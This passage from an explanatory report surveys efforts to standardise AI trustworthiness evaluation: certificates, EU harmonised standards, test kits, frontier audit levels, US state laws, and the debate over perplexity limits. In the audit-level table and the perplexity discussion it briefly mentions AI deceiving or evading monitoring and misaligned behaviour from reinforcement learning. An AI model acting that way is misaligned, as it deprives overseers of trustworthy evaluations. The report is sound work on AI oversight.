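| Measurement: agencies measure the same attribute differently | 56% | One rater judges privacy by reading the company's policy, another by trying to extract personal data from the model |
| Scope: agencies cover different attributes | 38% | Only one rater considers energy use |
| Weight: agencies give attributes different importance | 6% | One rater gives safety a weight of 0.6, another one third |

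These figures come from ratings of companies, mostly from 2014, and the same percentages may not apply to AI. But they suggest that the example of systems A and B could exaggerate the importance of weights. In that example everyone accepts the scores and can disagree only about the weights and the rule. ESG agencies disagreed so much about the scores themselves that agreeing on weights would have done little to reconcile their ratings. AI raters may well have the same problem, because safety and bias tests with similar names often rank models differently.

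The AI Safety Index and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, two overall ratings of AI companies, agree fairly well. Across the eight companies that both cover, their rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.79, and both put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the top three. But both ratings depend heavily on what companies publish, so the agreement may mostly reflect which companies disclose more.

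Agreement among one rater's scores can also be misleading. Berg and colleagues found that when a rating agency gave a company a high score in one category, it tended to give that company high scores in others. This "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores. An expert who admires or distrusts an AI company could easily let that opinion affect its grades in several domains of the AI Safety Index. Individual experts' grades would help show whether this happened, which is a good reason to publish them, even without names.

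Even with better measurement, someone would have to decide whose priorities the grade should reflect. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Signal in the Noise* that no single rule can represent people who care about different things. They give the example of a company that scores 60 for its treatment of women and 20 for its treatment of LGBTQ+ people, an average of 40. The company could treat women worse and LGBTQ+ people better and keep the same average, which most people would find unacceptable. Using the lowest score as the grade doesn't solve the problem either, because this change would count as an improvement.

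Voting can also fail to produce a clear winner. Suppose a hospital's safety officer ranks three AI systems X, Y, Z, its privacy officer ranks them Y, Z, X, and its equality officer ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so whichever system the hospital buys, a majority of the officers would have preferred another. Berg, Jay and colleagues therefore want regulators to standardise what companies disclose and make raters explain their methods, but let the ratings differ. Ratings would then differ because raters held different opinions, not because they disagreed about the facts.

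## Existing standards, certificates and audits

Standards bodies, certifiers and governments have already standardised parts of AI evaluation. A company can get a certificate for how it manages AI, run its model through a government-backed test kit, or hire an independent auditor. These options standardise different parts of the evaluation, and few produce results a buyer could use to compare two systems.

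### Five things a standard can fix

For the software that screens job applications, a standard vocabulary would define "bias". A management standard would require the supplier to have a procedure for finding bias and someone in charge of that procedure. A test method would specify the calculation, such as the ratio of two groups' selection rates, and a pass mark would set the lowest acceptable ratio. Rules on competence would determine who may do the test and sign the result.

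A buyer comparing two products mainly needs a common test method and an assessor who applies it properly. A pass mark shows whether both products are good enough, but not which is better.

A document also needs firm requirements before anyone can certify against it. ISO's drafting rules separate requirements from recommendations and permissions. Lewis, Hogan and colleagues (2020), in *Global Challenges in the Standardization of Ethics for Trustworthy AI*, used these categories to sort the statements in the EU's 2019 guidelines, the OECD principles and the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*. The EU guidelines expressed requirements in several ways, including "must", "required" and "critical", and some statements that seemed to be requests fitted none of the categories. A certifier can't fail a company for ignoring a recommendation, so someone has to rewrite a guideline before it can work as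 a standard.

The table shows what each of the main instruments fixes.

| Instrument | Vocabulary | Management process | Test method | Pass mark | Assessor competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989, AI terms | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001, managing AI in an organisation | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 42006, bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
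| EN 18286, quality management under the EU's AI Act | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI Verify, Singapore's test kit | No | Checklist | Yes | No | No |
| IEEE CertifAIEd, a certificate for AI products | No | Partly | No | Criteria chosen for each case | Yes |
| TRUSTED AI, TÜV Austria's certificate for AI systems | No | Partly | Yes | Depends on the use | TÜV Austria certifies |
| ETSI TR 104 180, data quality | Yes | No | Yes, for data only | Warning signs | No |
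| New York City's Local Law 144, hiring tools | No | No | Yes | No | Independence only |

AILuminate, which grades chatbots, sets both a test method and a pass mark. For most of the other properties that guidelines list, no widely used instrument sets both.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies an organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies, roles and procedures for managing AI. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, monitor how well its procedures work, and correct failures. An annex lists 38 controls covering matters such as data quality and the reporting of concerns. The organisation must state which controls apply and justify leaving out the rest.

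A certifier usually reads an organisation's documents first, then visits to see whether staff follow them. If the policy requires an impact assessment before every release, the certifier picks some releases and asks to see their assessments. A missing assessment counts against the organisation. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

The certifier does not test the company's chatbot with a standard set of questions. Suppose two companies sell chatbots that answer questions about medicines, and both identify wrong doses as a serious risk. One decides to tolerate a wrong dose in 1 answer out of 1,000, the other in 1 out of 50. Both test their chatbots, record the results and fix any version that exceeds their own limit. A certifier could find that both companies had met the standard, even if one chatbot gives wrong doses 20 times as often as the other. A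 strict certifier might question the looser limit, but the standard does not set a maximum error rate.

The certificate may also cover only part of a company. A buyer can learn little about a company's hiring software from a certificate that covers the development of its customer service product, so the stated scope matters as much as the certificate.

ISO/IEC 42001 can still help buyers exclude careless suppliers, because a company without any procedure for handling complaints about its AI would struggle to get a certificate. The standard is also widely known. In the survey by McKinsey and Stanford HAI, 36% of organisations cited it as an influence, compared with 43% for the EU's AI Act, though being influenced by a standard takes much less than getting certified.

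### How European harmonised standards work

The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. For example, a system must be appropriately accurate, but the Act does not specify a test or a percentage. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the technical detail.

A provider that follows such a standard gets a presumption of conformity: authorities assume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers may use another method, but then they have to show that their system meets those requirements. According to the European Commission's request for the standards, the presumption applies to Articles 9 to 15, which include requirements on risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

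CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write the standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. National members comment and vote on each draft during the enquiry stage. The Commission then checks whether the finished text reflects the law. The presumption begins only when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a later one, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service that was updated in October 2026. By then one harmonised standard was in place and the others were still in development.

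| Subject | Standard ("pr" marks a draft) | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July; in the Official Journal since October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry draft issued in May |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry began in May; publication planned for January 2027 |
| Logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229, in two parts | In development |
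| Managing bias | prEN 18283 | In development |
| Quality of datasets | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) introduces the finished standard with the words "This standard changes everything". That may be only slightly exaggerated for a provider's lawyers, because providers now have an agreed way to organise their compliance work. BSI, the British standards body, lists the activities this covers, including design, data management, testing, technical documentation and monitoring after a product goes on sale. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates the standard's legal effect to 14 October 2026.

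Much less has changed for a buyer. EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, and Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" here means compliance. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the standard covers how a provider works. Presumptions of conformity covering a product's accuracy, robustness or data depend on the unfinished standards. Even those may not produce comparable scores, because the range of high-risk uses may force them to let each provider choose its own metrics and thresholds.

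The committee has also had to trade thoroughness for speed. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC announced in its *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a draft with a positive enquiry could skip the usual final vote, and that the committee would deal with members' comments in the next version. This exceptional measure gets standards out sooner, but a first edition may contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out, and two providers could soon hold certificates for different editions. In November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the work more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

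None of this yet applies to general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The European Parliament's research service found that the Commission had not requested standards for them by October 2026. It points their developers to a voluntary code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. People comparing chatbots will therefore not be able to use European harmonised standards for some time.

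### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Missing standards were a main reason for the delay, but not the only one. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that changed the dates, lists late standards first both times it explains the problem. It also lists late common specifications and other guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for assessing conformity. According to the preamble, these delays together threatened the effective application of the rules and could have raised costs significantly. Some countries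 would still have had no authority ready to enforce the rules even if CEN and CENELEC had finished the standards on time.

The episode is good evidence that companies and governments find general requirements hard to apply without technical detail. In the same preamble, the legislators expected timely standards and guidance to reduce "divergent interpretation and uneven application" across EU countries, which is close to the argument for a standard evaluation practice. But they were worried about compliance and its costs, and did not claim that the standards would let buyers rank products.

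Other parts of the law will make comparison harder for a while. A system already on the market before the rules apply can stay there without certification as long as its design doesn't change significantly. In 2028 an employer might therefore choose between a new hiring tool that has gone through a conformity assessment and an older one that has not. The employer could not conclude that the older tool was worse, because the Act had not required an assessment of it. The law also lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form of quality management that was previously reserved for the smallest.

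For most uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, including hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Where the Act requires an outside assessor, only a body designated for that type of AI system may do the work.

The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias. The new law extends this permission to the companies that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI. This should make bias easier to measure, so European auditors may have less trouble with missing data than the New York auditors did.

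### AI Verify and IEEE CertifAIEd

Some schemes assess a particular product. Singapore's AI Verify combines software tests with a checklist. The original software tests fairness, explainability and robustness in models that classify or predict from tables and images. It can, for instance, calculate how a model's error rates differ between groups, estimate how much each input contributes to a decision, and alter the inputs to see how far accuracy falls. For the remaining principles, such as accountability and human oversight, the company describes its procedures in the checklist and supplies evidence. A separate toolkit, Project Moonshot, runs benchmarks and adversarial prompts on language models.

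A buyer can directly compare AI Verify results from two companies if both ran the same test with the same settings and data. No management certificate allows such a comparison. But AI Verify sets no pass mark, and each company chooses which fairness metric to use. For Systems X and Y, the two hiring tools whose ranking reversed when the definition of fairness changed, each company could report the metric on which its own system did better. Companies would also normally test on their own data, so even results on the same metric could cover different groups of applicants.

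IEEE CertifAIEd relies more on expert judgement. It covers transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. A trained assessor considers how the product will be used and what could go wrong, selects the relevant criteria, and checks the developer's evidence against them. Products that pass receive a mark. Choosing criteria for each case makes sense because a tool that sorts emails needs less scrutiny than one that decides on loans. It also means the same mark on those two products stands for different amounts of evidence.

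### TÜV Austria's certificate and the size of a test

TRUSTIFAI is an Austrian joint venture between the testing company TÜV Austria, a software research centre in Hagenberg and the Johannes Kepler University Linz. Its announcement, *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (APA-OTS, 2026), describes the TRUSTED AI scheme, which covers performance, robustness, reliability, secure software development, data protection and responsible use. A company can start with an initial review, find out what it lacks, go through technical inspections and receive a certificate from TÜV Austria.

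The certificate concerns whether a system is good enough for one defined use, which makes it possible to set a meaningful pass mark and work out how large the test must be. Suppose a system that checks welds must miss fewer than 1% of defects. A system that missed exactly 1% would still have about a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of catching every defect in 100 randomly chosen defective welds, so a perfect score on 100 welds would prove little. With 300 welds, that chance falls to about 5%, so an assessor who wants 95% confidence needs roughly 300 defective welds and no misses. The test also has to use welds like those in the customer's factory, because a good result on steel might not hold for aluminium.

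Two weld checkers that passed the same test would be comparable in a way that two companies with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are not. But buyers would need to see the test, and the announcement includes no pass marks or results. People close to TRUSTIFAI also sit on the committees writing the EU's standards. This probably keeps the scheme in line with future requirements, but it gives the same group of experts a role in both writing the rules and selling certificates.

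### ETSI's 18 metrics for data

In 2026, ETSI, Europe's standards organisation for telecommunications, published TR 104 180, a technical report that defines 18 measures of data quality and gives a formula for each. Markovic (2026), in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*, summarises the four groups of measures: basic quality, such as completeness and accuracy; usability, such as whether the data is current and traceable to its source; fairness; and privacy. The working group behind the report also built a free tool that scores any dataset.

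The researchers tried the metrics on two public datasets. Sensor readings from aircraft engines did well, but a US census dataset did not. Researchers have long used the census data to train models that predict whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. About 31% of the men in it earned that much, compared with about 11% of the women, and the report treats a gap that large as a warning sign for bias. Age, race, sex and country together were enough to identify some people, and sensitive details were in plain text.

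The privacy results point to specific faults that someone could fix. The fairness result is harder to interpret, because a gap in earnings may come from a skewed sample or from an accurate sample of a society in which women earned less. The number would be the same in both cases, but better data would help only in the first. Deleting race and sex to protect people's identities would also hide any gap between groups.

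Formulas of this kind let people compare two datasets, which most guidelines don't, but not the models trained on those datasets. Two developers could start from the same dataset, with the same 18 scores, and one could produce a model that exaggerates the earnings gap while the other produces a model that corrects for it.

### NIST's guidance on running tests

NIST has worked more on how to test AI systems than on what scores to require. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation released NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. The draft covers choosing a benchmark that suits the purpose, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST has also been preparing a "zero draft" on testing, evaluation, verification and validation, an early text for standards bodies to develop further.

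NIST's practices come close to the shared measurement process that Wallach and colleagues want. They could prevent some of the faults in existing safety benchmarks, such as results reported without an estimate of uncertainty. The reporting standard STREAM has a similar purpose for tests of chemical and biological risk. But developers do not have to follow NIST's practices, and two laboratories that did could still choose benchmarks that rank models differently.

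### The market for independent assurance in the UK

The New York audits based on random scores showed that a standard's usefulness depends on the people who check it. The UK government has been considering how buyers could tell good assessors from bad ones.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts over 524 companies that sell AI assurance in the UK. They contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, which the roadmap projects will grow to more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to AI adoption. Independent firms that check other companies' systems make up a fairly small part of this market. The rest includes companies that develop assurance tools or assess their own AI.

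The roadmap lists quality among the market's main problems, along with skills shortages and assessors' limited access to the information they need. Quality is hard to check partly because AI has few agreed tests. In an established field, an accreditation body checks that a laboratory applies an agreed test correctly, but in AI it has little to check a firm against. The department therefore preferred to begin with the assessors, through a code of ethics, a description of the skills they need and eventually a professional certificate or register.

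Certifying assessors should remove some incompetent ones, but it wouldn't make their conclusions comparable, because two well-qualified assessors might still use different tests. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, goes further for one narrow task by setting requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It can make those certificates more consistent, but they still describe how a company manages AI rather than the AI systems themselves.

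### Four levels of assurance for frontier developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits for companies whose AI is at most about a year behind the best available. Auditors would see confidential information, check the company's safety and security claims, and examine the whole organisation, including AI it uses only internally. The proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

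Its most useful idea for comparison is a scale that shows how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents and interviews | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
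| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the inside of key systems, decision records, staff across the company | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

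A claim about cyberattacks illustrates the difference between the first two levels. After a level 1 audit, the auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel attacks. The auditor would have relied largely on the company's account of how it trained and released the model. In a level 2 audit, the auditor would repeat some of the company's internal tests, check records of the release decision, and confirm that the audited model was the one customers were using. This could reveal that the company published only its favourable results, which a level 1 audit might well miss.

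Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they judged level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be feasible by the middle of the year with enough investment. Levels 3 and 4 still needed new technology, such as secure logs to prove what a company has trained.

A higher level does not mean a safer company, because an auditor could conclude with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are very poor. Ranking companies by level would therefore be a mistake. Published audits are also likely to look better than auditors' initial findings, because companies could fix problems before the report came out. That is good for safety, but readers might be unable to tell whether a company was careful from the start or hurried to make repairs.

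The proposal addresses several weaknesses of existing audits. It calls for a standard report structure that gives the scope and level of each audit, and for conclusions that expire when a system changes. To keep companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, it would standardise the terms of engagement and require the company and the auditor to disclose financial ties. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit. The proposal also recommends an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees financial auditors.

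Several contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI, and such organisations would gain business from the plan. This is a reason to treat the cost and readiness estimates with some care, but not to dismiss the scale, which openly lists what each kind of audit would miss. The proposal's larger limitation for a general comparison is that hiring bias is not one of its main concerns. An employer could read a clean level 2 report without learning whether the developer's model treats applicants equally.

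### California, New York and Illinois

US states have begun turning some of these practices into law for the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' November 2026 article "New York RAISE Act", these developers will also have to publish frameworks, but must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

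Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. In "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require such audits.

The California and New York laws therefore mainly standardise disclosure. Readers will be able to find every large developer's framework, but the thresholds will still differ. Incident reports may be somewhat easier to compare, as long as readers allow for different reporting deadlines and numbers of users, since more users create more opportunities for something to go wrong.

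How useful the Illinois audits are for comparing companies will depend on the criteria auditors apply. If each developer is checked against that developer's own framework, a company with modest commitments could get a cleaner report than one that sometimes missed ambitious commitments. OpenAI's framework has a threshold for cyberattacks and Anthropic's does not, so such audits could examine how OpenAI handles its models' hacking abilities but not how Anthropic does.

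## Arguments for and against a single standard evaluation

Existing standards and laws leave most comparisons between AI systems to the buyer. The argument for agreeing on a standard evaluation has four premises.

1. Buyers and regulators have to choose between AI systems.
2. They need comparable evidence to choose well.
3. Developers will not produce comparable evidence without outside pressure.
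4. A shared evaluation practice would produce it.

Each premise is partly true, but together they support something more modest than one test for everything.

### Do regulators need rankings?

A regulator usually decides only whether a product may be sold, so a pass mark is enough, but an employer buying a hiring tool has to choose between products.

Checking whether a system meets a pass mark often takes much less testing than ranking it against others. Suppose a regulator allows hiring tools to misread at most 5% of job applications. A tool that misreads 2% would probably pass a strict test of about 300 applications. Showing that this tool is better than one that misreads 2.5% would take about 11,000 applications for each tool, if the tester accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and a 20% risk of missing a real one. The advantage disappears near the limit, because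 a tool that misreads 4.5% would also need about 11,000 applications to show that it meets the limit.

Regulators need some order of priority for inspections, but a few broad risk bands would probably be enough. Buyers can also use a pass mark to narrow the list of systems and then choose by price, unless the remaining differences in trustworthiness matter to them. The first premise therefore supports rankings for some buyers and pass marks for most regulators.

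### Can buyers get the evidence without a standard?

A large employer can run two hiring tools on its own past applications and get results that are comparable, and more relevant than results on another employer's applicants. But the employer needs the suppliers' cooperation, enough applications, and a way to judge who was qualified without repeating its past decisions. A shop that hires six people a year can't do this. Small buyers and the public therefore depend much more on published comparisons than large companies do.

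Whether developers will provide such comparisons on their own depends on what the tests measure. They already voluntarily report many of the same capability benchmarks, probably because high scores attract customers, but they rarely report the same safety or fairness tests. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The company also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. OpenAI has published different figures. Both companies are voluntarily disclosing more, but readers still can't compare their figures, so the third premise mostly holds.

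The fourth premise has more serious problems. In *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, McCormack and Bendechache (2024) reviewed 63 publications and sorted their evaluation criteria by the EU's seven requirements. They found many metrics for fairness, several for technical robustness and safety, a handful for privacy and transparency, and none for human oversight, accountability, or social and environmental well-being. A committee could standardise questions about the last three, but it has no established metrics to choose from.

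Researchers who might develop a standard for all of trustworthiness also tend to work separately. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half on AI ethics and half on AI safety, and had a language model rate how far each engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Some of this is specialisation, since a paper on one fairness metric has little reason to discuss runaway AI. But only 59 papers made a serious attempt to connect the two fields' problems, which suggests that a committee writing a single standard would find few existing proposals covering both.

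### A hiring metric is wrong for a clinic

Many researchers object to a single standard because trustworthiness depends on what people use a system for. A hospital cares about missed diagnoses, so a comparison of selection rates would be of little use to it. McCormack and Bendechache found no consistent approach to evaluation in the literature, and they attribute this partly to the need to tailor evaluations to each use.

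An evaluation can be tailored to a single use, such as mortgage lending. In a study that McCormack and Bendechache describe, Lee and Floridi scored five lending algorithms on equality of opportunity and five other measures of fairness and accuracy. They concluded that no existing fairness metric suited mortgage lending, so they built a new one from existing parts. People then had to decide which trade-off between the measures to accept.

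The usual reply is to write a standard for each use. In a separate review of governance methods, McCormack and Bendechache recommended benchmarks and acceptable thresholds for each use case. Their survey doesn't set such thresholds, but its list of considerations for mortgage lending looks like a first draft of a standard for one use. The list includes whether applicants can challenge a decision, whether bank staff can override the system, and how well the system withstands attack.

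Setting a separate standard for each use works best for common uses with settled laws and plenty of data. It is less clear how finely to divide the uses. Tools that screen warehouse workers and surgeons are both hiring tools, but the harm from selecting an unqualified person is very different. If every variant had its own standard, few products would share one, and buyers could rarely compare products. A general-purpose chatbot also has too many uses for its developer to test them all, so a hospital or school would have to test the product it builds on that chatbot.

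### A known test invites gaming

Developers who know how a test works can raise their scores without improving their systems. According to the survey, Llorca and colleagues recommended public benchmarks for attacks on machine-learning systems but also warned that developers might game them.

Gaming was one of the main issues in a recent exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic, which concerned capability rather than trustworthiness. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed evolving limits on AI's abilities relative to people's and referred to perplexity as a way to measure progress.

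Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The text is divided into N tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and p is the probability the model gave to each correct token:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × sum of ln p]

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4. A lower perplexity is better. The part in square brackets is the loss, which developers often report instead. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity, among other limits, until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

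On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One was that developers could game it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Kaplan argued that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit with almost no downside.

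Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A very capable model could manage without the letter Z, but if it gave Z a probability of zero, its perplexity would be infinite. A smaller change might be harder to notice. If a developer trained a model with a loss of 2 (a perplexity of about 7.4) to give one token in a hundred a probability of one in a million, its perplexity would rise to about 8.3, although it would predict the other 99 tokens just as well.

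Another drawback is that loss covers only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. It misses what the model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of overall capability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to a larger gap between GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149. Kaplan also worried that companies would respond to a limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour.

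Even honest developers could report figures that can't be compared. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that perplexity scores depend on the data and on how a model splits text into tokens. For example, if two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 160, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their perplexities are about 5.0 and 7.4. Testers could correct for tokenization by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead.

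Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit as part of a larger scheme. They think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset, that auditors would probably catch flagrant gaming, and that developers could amend the rules as they learned. They also consider a concrete number harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. They admit some cases would be unclear, such as a company that changes how it divides text for its own reasons. Kaplan's answer was to track loss alongside overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

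The exchange is only indirect evidence about trustworthiness tests, because developers facing a capability limit would want their models to look weak, while developers whose models are tested for fairness or safety want them to look good. But the defences against both kinds of manipulation are similar. A tester can keep some questions secret, replace them regularly and compare the results with those on the published questions. If a hiring tool treats groups equally on the published applications but not on new ones, the developer has probably tuned it to the test. Secret questions make it harder for outsiders to check the test, so someone independent would have to inspect the questions.

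### Locking in a weak test

A standard can also keep a bad test in use. Lewis and colleagues warn that AI may develop faster than international committees can agree. By the time a committee finishes, companies may have built their procedures around a test that no longer works, which would give them a reason to resist changing it.

The four-fifths rule in US employment law shows how long a simple test can last. Federal agencies adopted it in 1978, and auditors still use it to interpret the ratio of two groups' selection rates. The ratio does not account for the number of applicants. If an employer selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.84 and passes the 0.8 threshold, although chance could hardly explain the gap. If an employer selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.60 and fails, but if every applicant had a 40% chance of selection, two groups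 of ten would differ by at least two people about half the time. The 1978 guidelines also directed agencies to consider statistical significance and small numbers, but these qualifications are much harder to remember than the threshold.

One remedy is to give each version of a test an expiry date. Scores from different versions can't be compared directly, so testers would have to run both for a while. If hiring tools typically score five points lower on the new version, buyers can allow for the harder test when comparing a new tool with an older one.

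Developers can get locked into a flawed test even without a formal standard. They still report accuracy on the BBQ benchmark as a measure of bias, though no standards body required it and it correlates more closely with reasoning than with other bias tests. A formal standard at least has a procedure for revising it and a body that handles complaints. The risk of lock-in is greatest when a law requires the test, because developers must then keep using it even after it becomes outdated.

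### Who decides how much unfairness is acceptable?

Suppose a hiring tool selects half of all male applicants. If a standard requires the selection rate for women to be at least 0.8 times the rate for men, the tool could select as few as 40% of the women. With 10,000 female applicants, that would be 1,000 fewer women than equal selection rates would give. Raising the minimum ratio to 0.9 would reduce the largest allowed shortfall to 500. Statisticians can calculate these numbers, but they have no special authority to decide which shortfall is acceptable.

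In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) objected that much of the real rule-making under the EU's plans would take place in standardisation, and that the bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, were private organisations with little experience of fundamental rights. The European Parliament could not veto a harmonised standard, and groups representing the public had limited means to take part.

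Lewis and colleagues raise a related problem at the international level. ISO and IEC work under World Trade Organization principles meant to reduce trade barriers, and their members come from countries with different values. Lewis and colleagues argue that legal interpretation should settle differences in values where suitable law exists, and that politics should settle them where it does not. They also worry that the few companies with the most data and AI capability could skew the consensus.

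Legislators could set the threshold while standards bodies specify how to measure it. This would be a clear improvement, but legislators would have to choose the definition of fairness as well. Some definitions conflict, so a committee that chooses selection rates over true-positive rates is also deciding whose complaint counts.

In *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) offer another answer, which is for standards to require a minimum of testing, documentation and public reporting, so that people with the legitimacy to make the ethical decisions have the information they need. They prefer this to having standards bodies settle the ethical questions themselves, which would lack democratic legitimacy, or write down whatever consensus they find, which could create a false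 sense of safety and leave developers to fill the gaps. Their proposal answers the objection fairly well where someone has the legitimacy to decide. An employer choosing a hiring tool is a doubtful case, because job applicants bear the consequences and have no say in the purchase.

### Costs for small companies

Much of the cost of testing is the same whatever the size of the company. A $300,000 audit would take 10% of the annual revenue of a supplier that earns $3 million, but only 0.01% for one that earns $3 billion. Small suppliers might leave the market, and buyers would have better evidence about fewer products. Lewis and colleagues add that large organisations can bring immense legal and technical expertise to a conflict with regulators, which gives them a further advantage when the rules are unclear.

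Improving a system may cost less than proving that it has improved. McCormack and Bendechache expect businesses to bear some cost in meeting trustworthiness metrics, but they cite Kozodoi and colleagues, who found that lenders could make credit scoring fairer at relatively little cost to profit. That result covers only credit scoring and excludes the cost of an audit.

A shared test can also save money. If 50 suppliers each had to satisfy 40 employers with different questionnaires, they would complete up to 2,000 questionnaires. With one accepted test, each supplier would take it once, for a total of 50 tests. Small suppliers benefit most because they have the fewest staff to answer questionnaires. Whether they gain overall depends on the test's design. A free test kit and a short reporting form would probably help them, but a compulsory audit by one of a few approved firms probably would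 not. Lawmakers can also scale the duties to the risk or subsidise the tests. Exempting small companies altogether would be a poor solution because a biased hiring tool harms applicants just as much when its maker is small.

### Three designs for a hiring standard

Three possible designs would treat Systems X and Y, the hiring tools from the earlier example, differently. X selects the same share of qualified people from both groups, but its overall selection rate for group A is twice that for group B. Y selects from both groups at the same overall rate, but it selects a smaller share of the qualified people in group A than in group B.

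| Design | What it makes comparable | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One universal score | Every AI system, on a single scale | Whether the score means anything for hiring; who chose the definitions and weights |
| A common core with a profile for each use | Basic properties across all systems; fairness across hiring tools | Which fairness measure and pass mark the profile should contain; where one use ends and another begins |
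| Common methods and reporting, with no common threshold | Each separate result for X and Y | Whether either tool is good enough |

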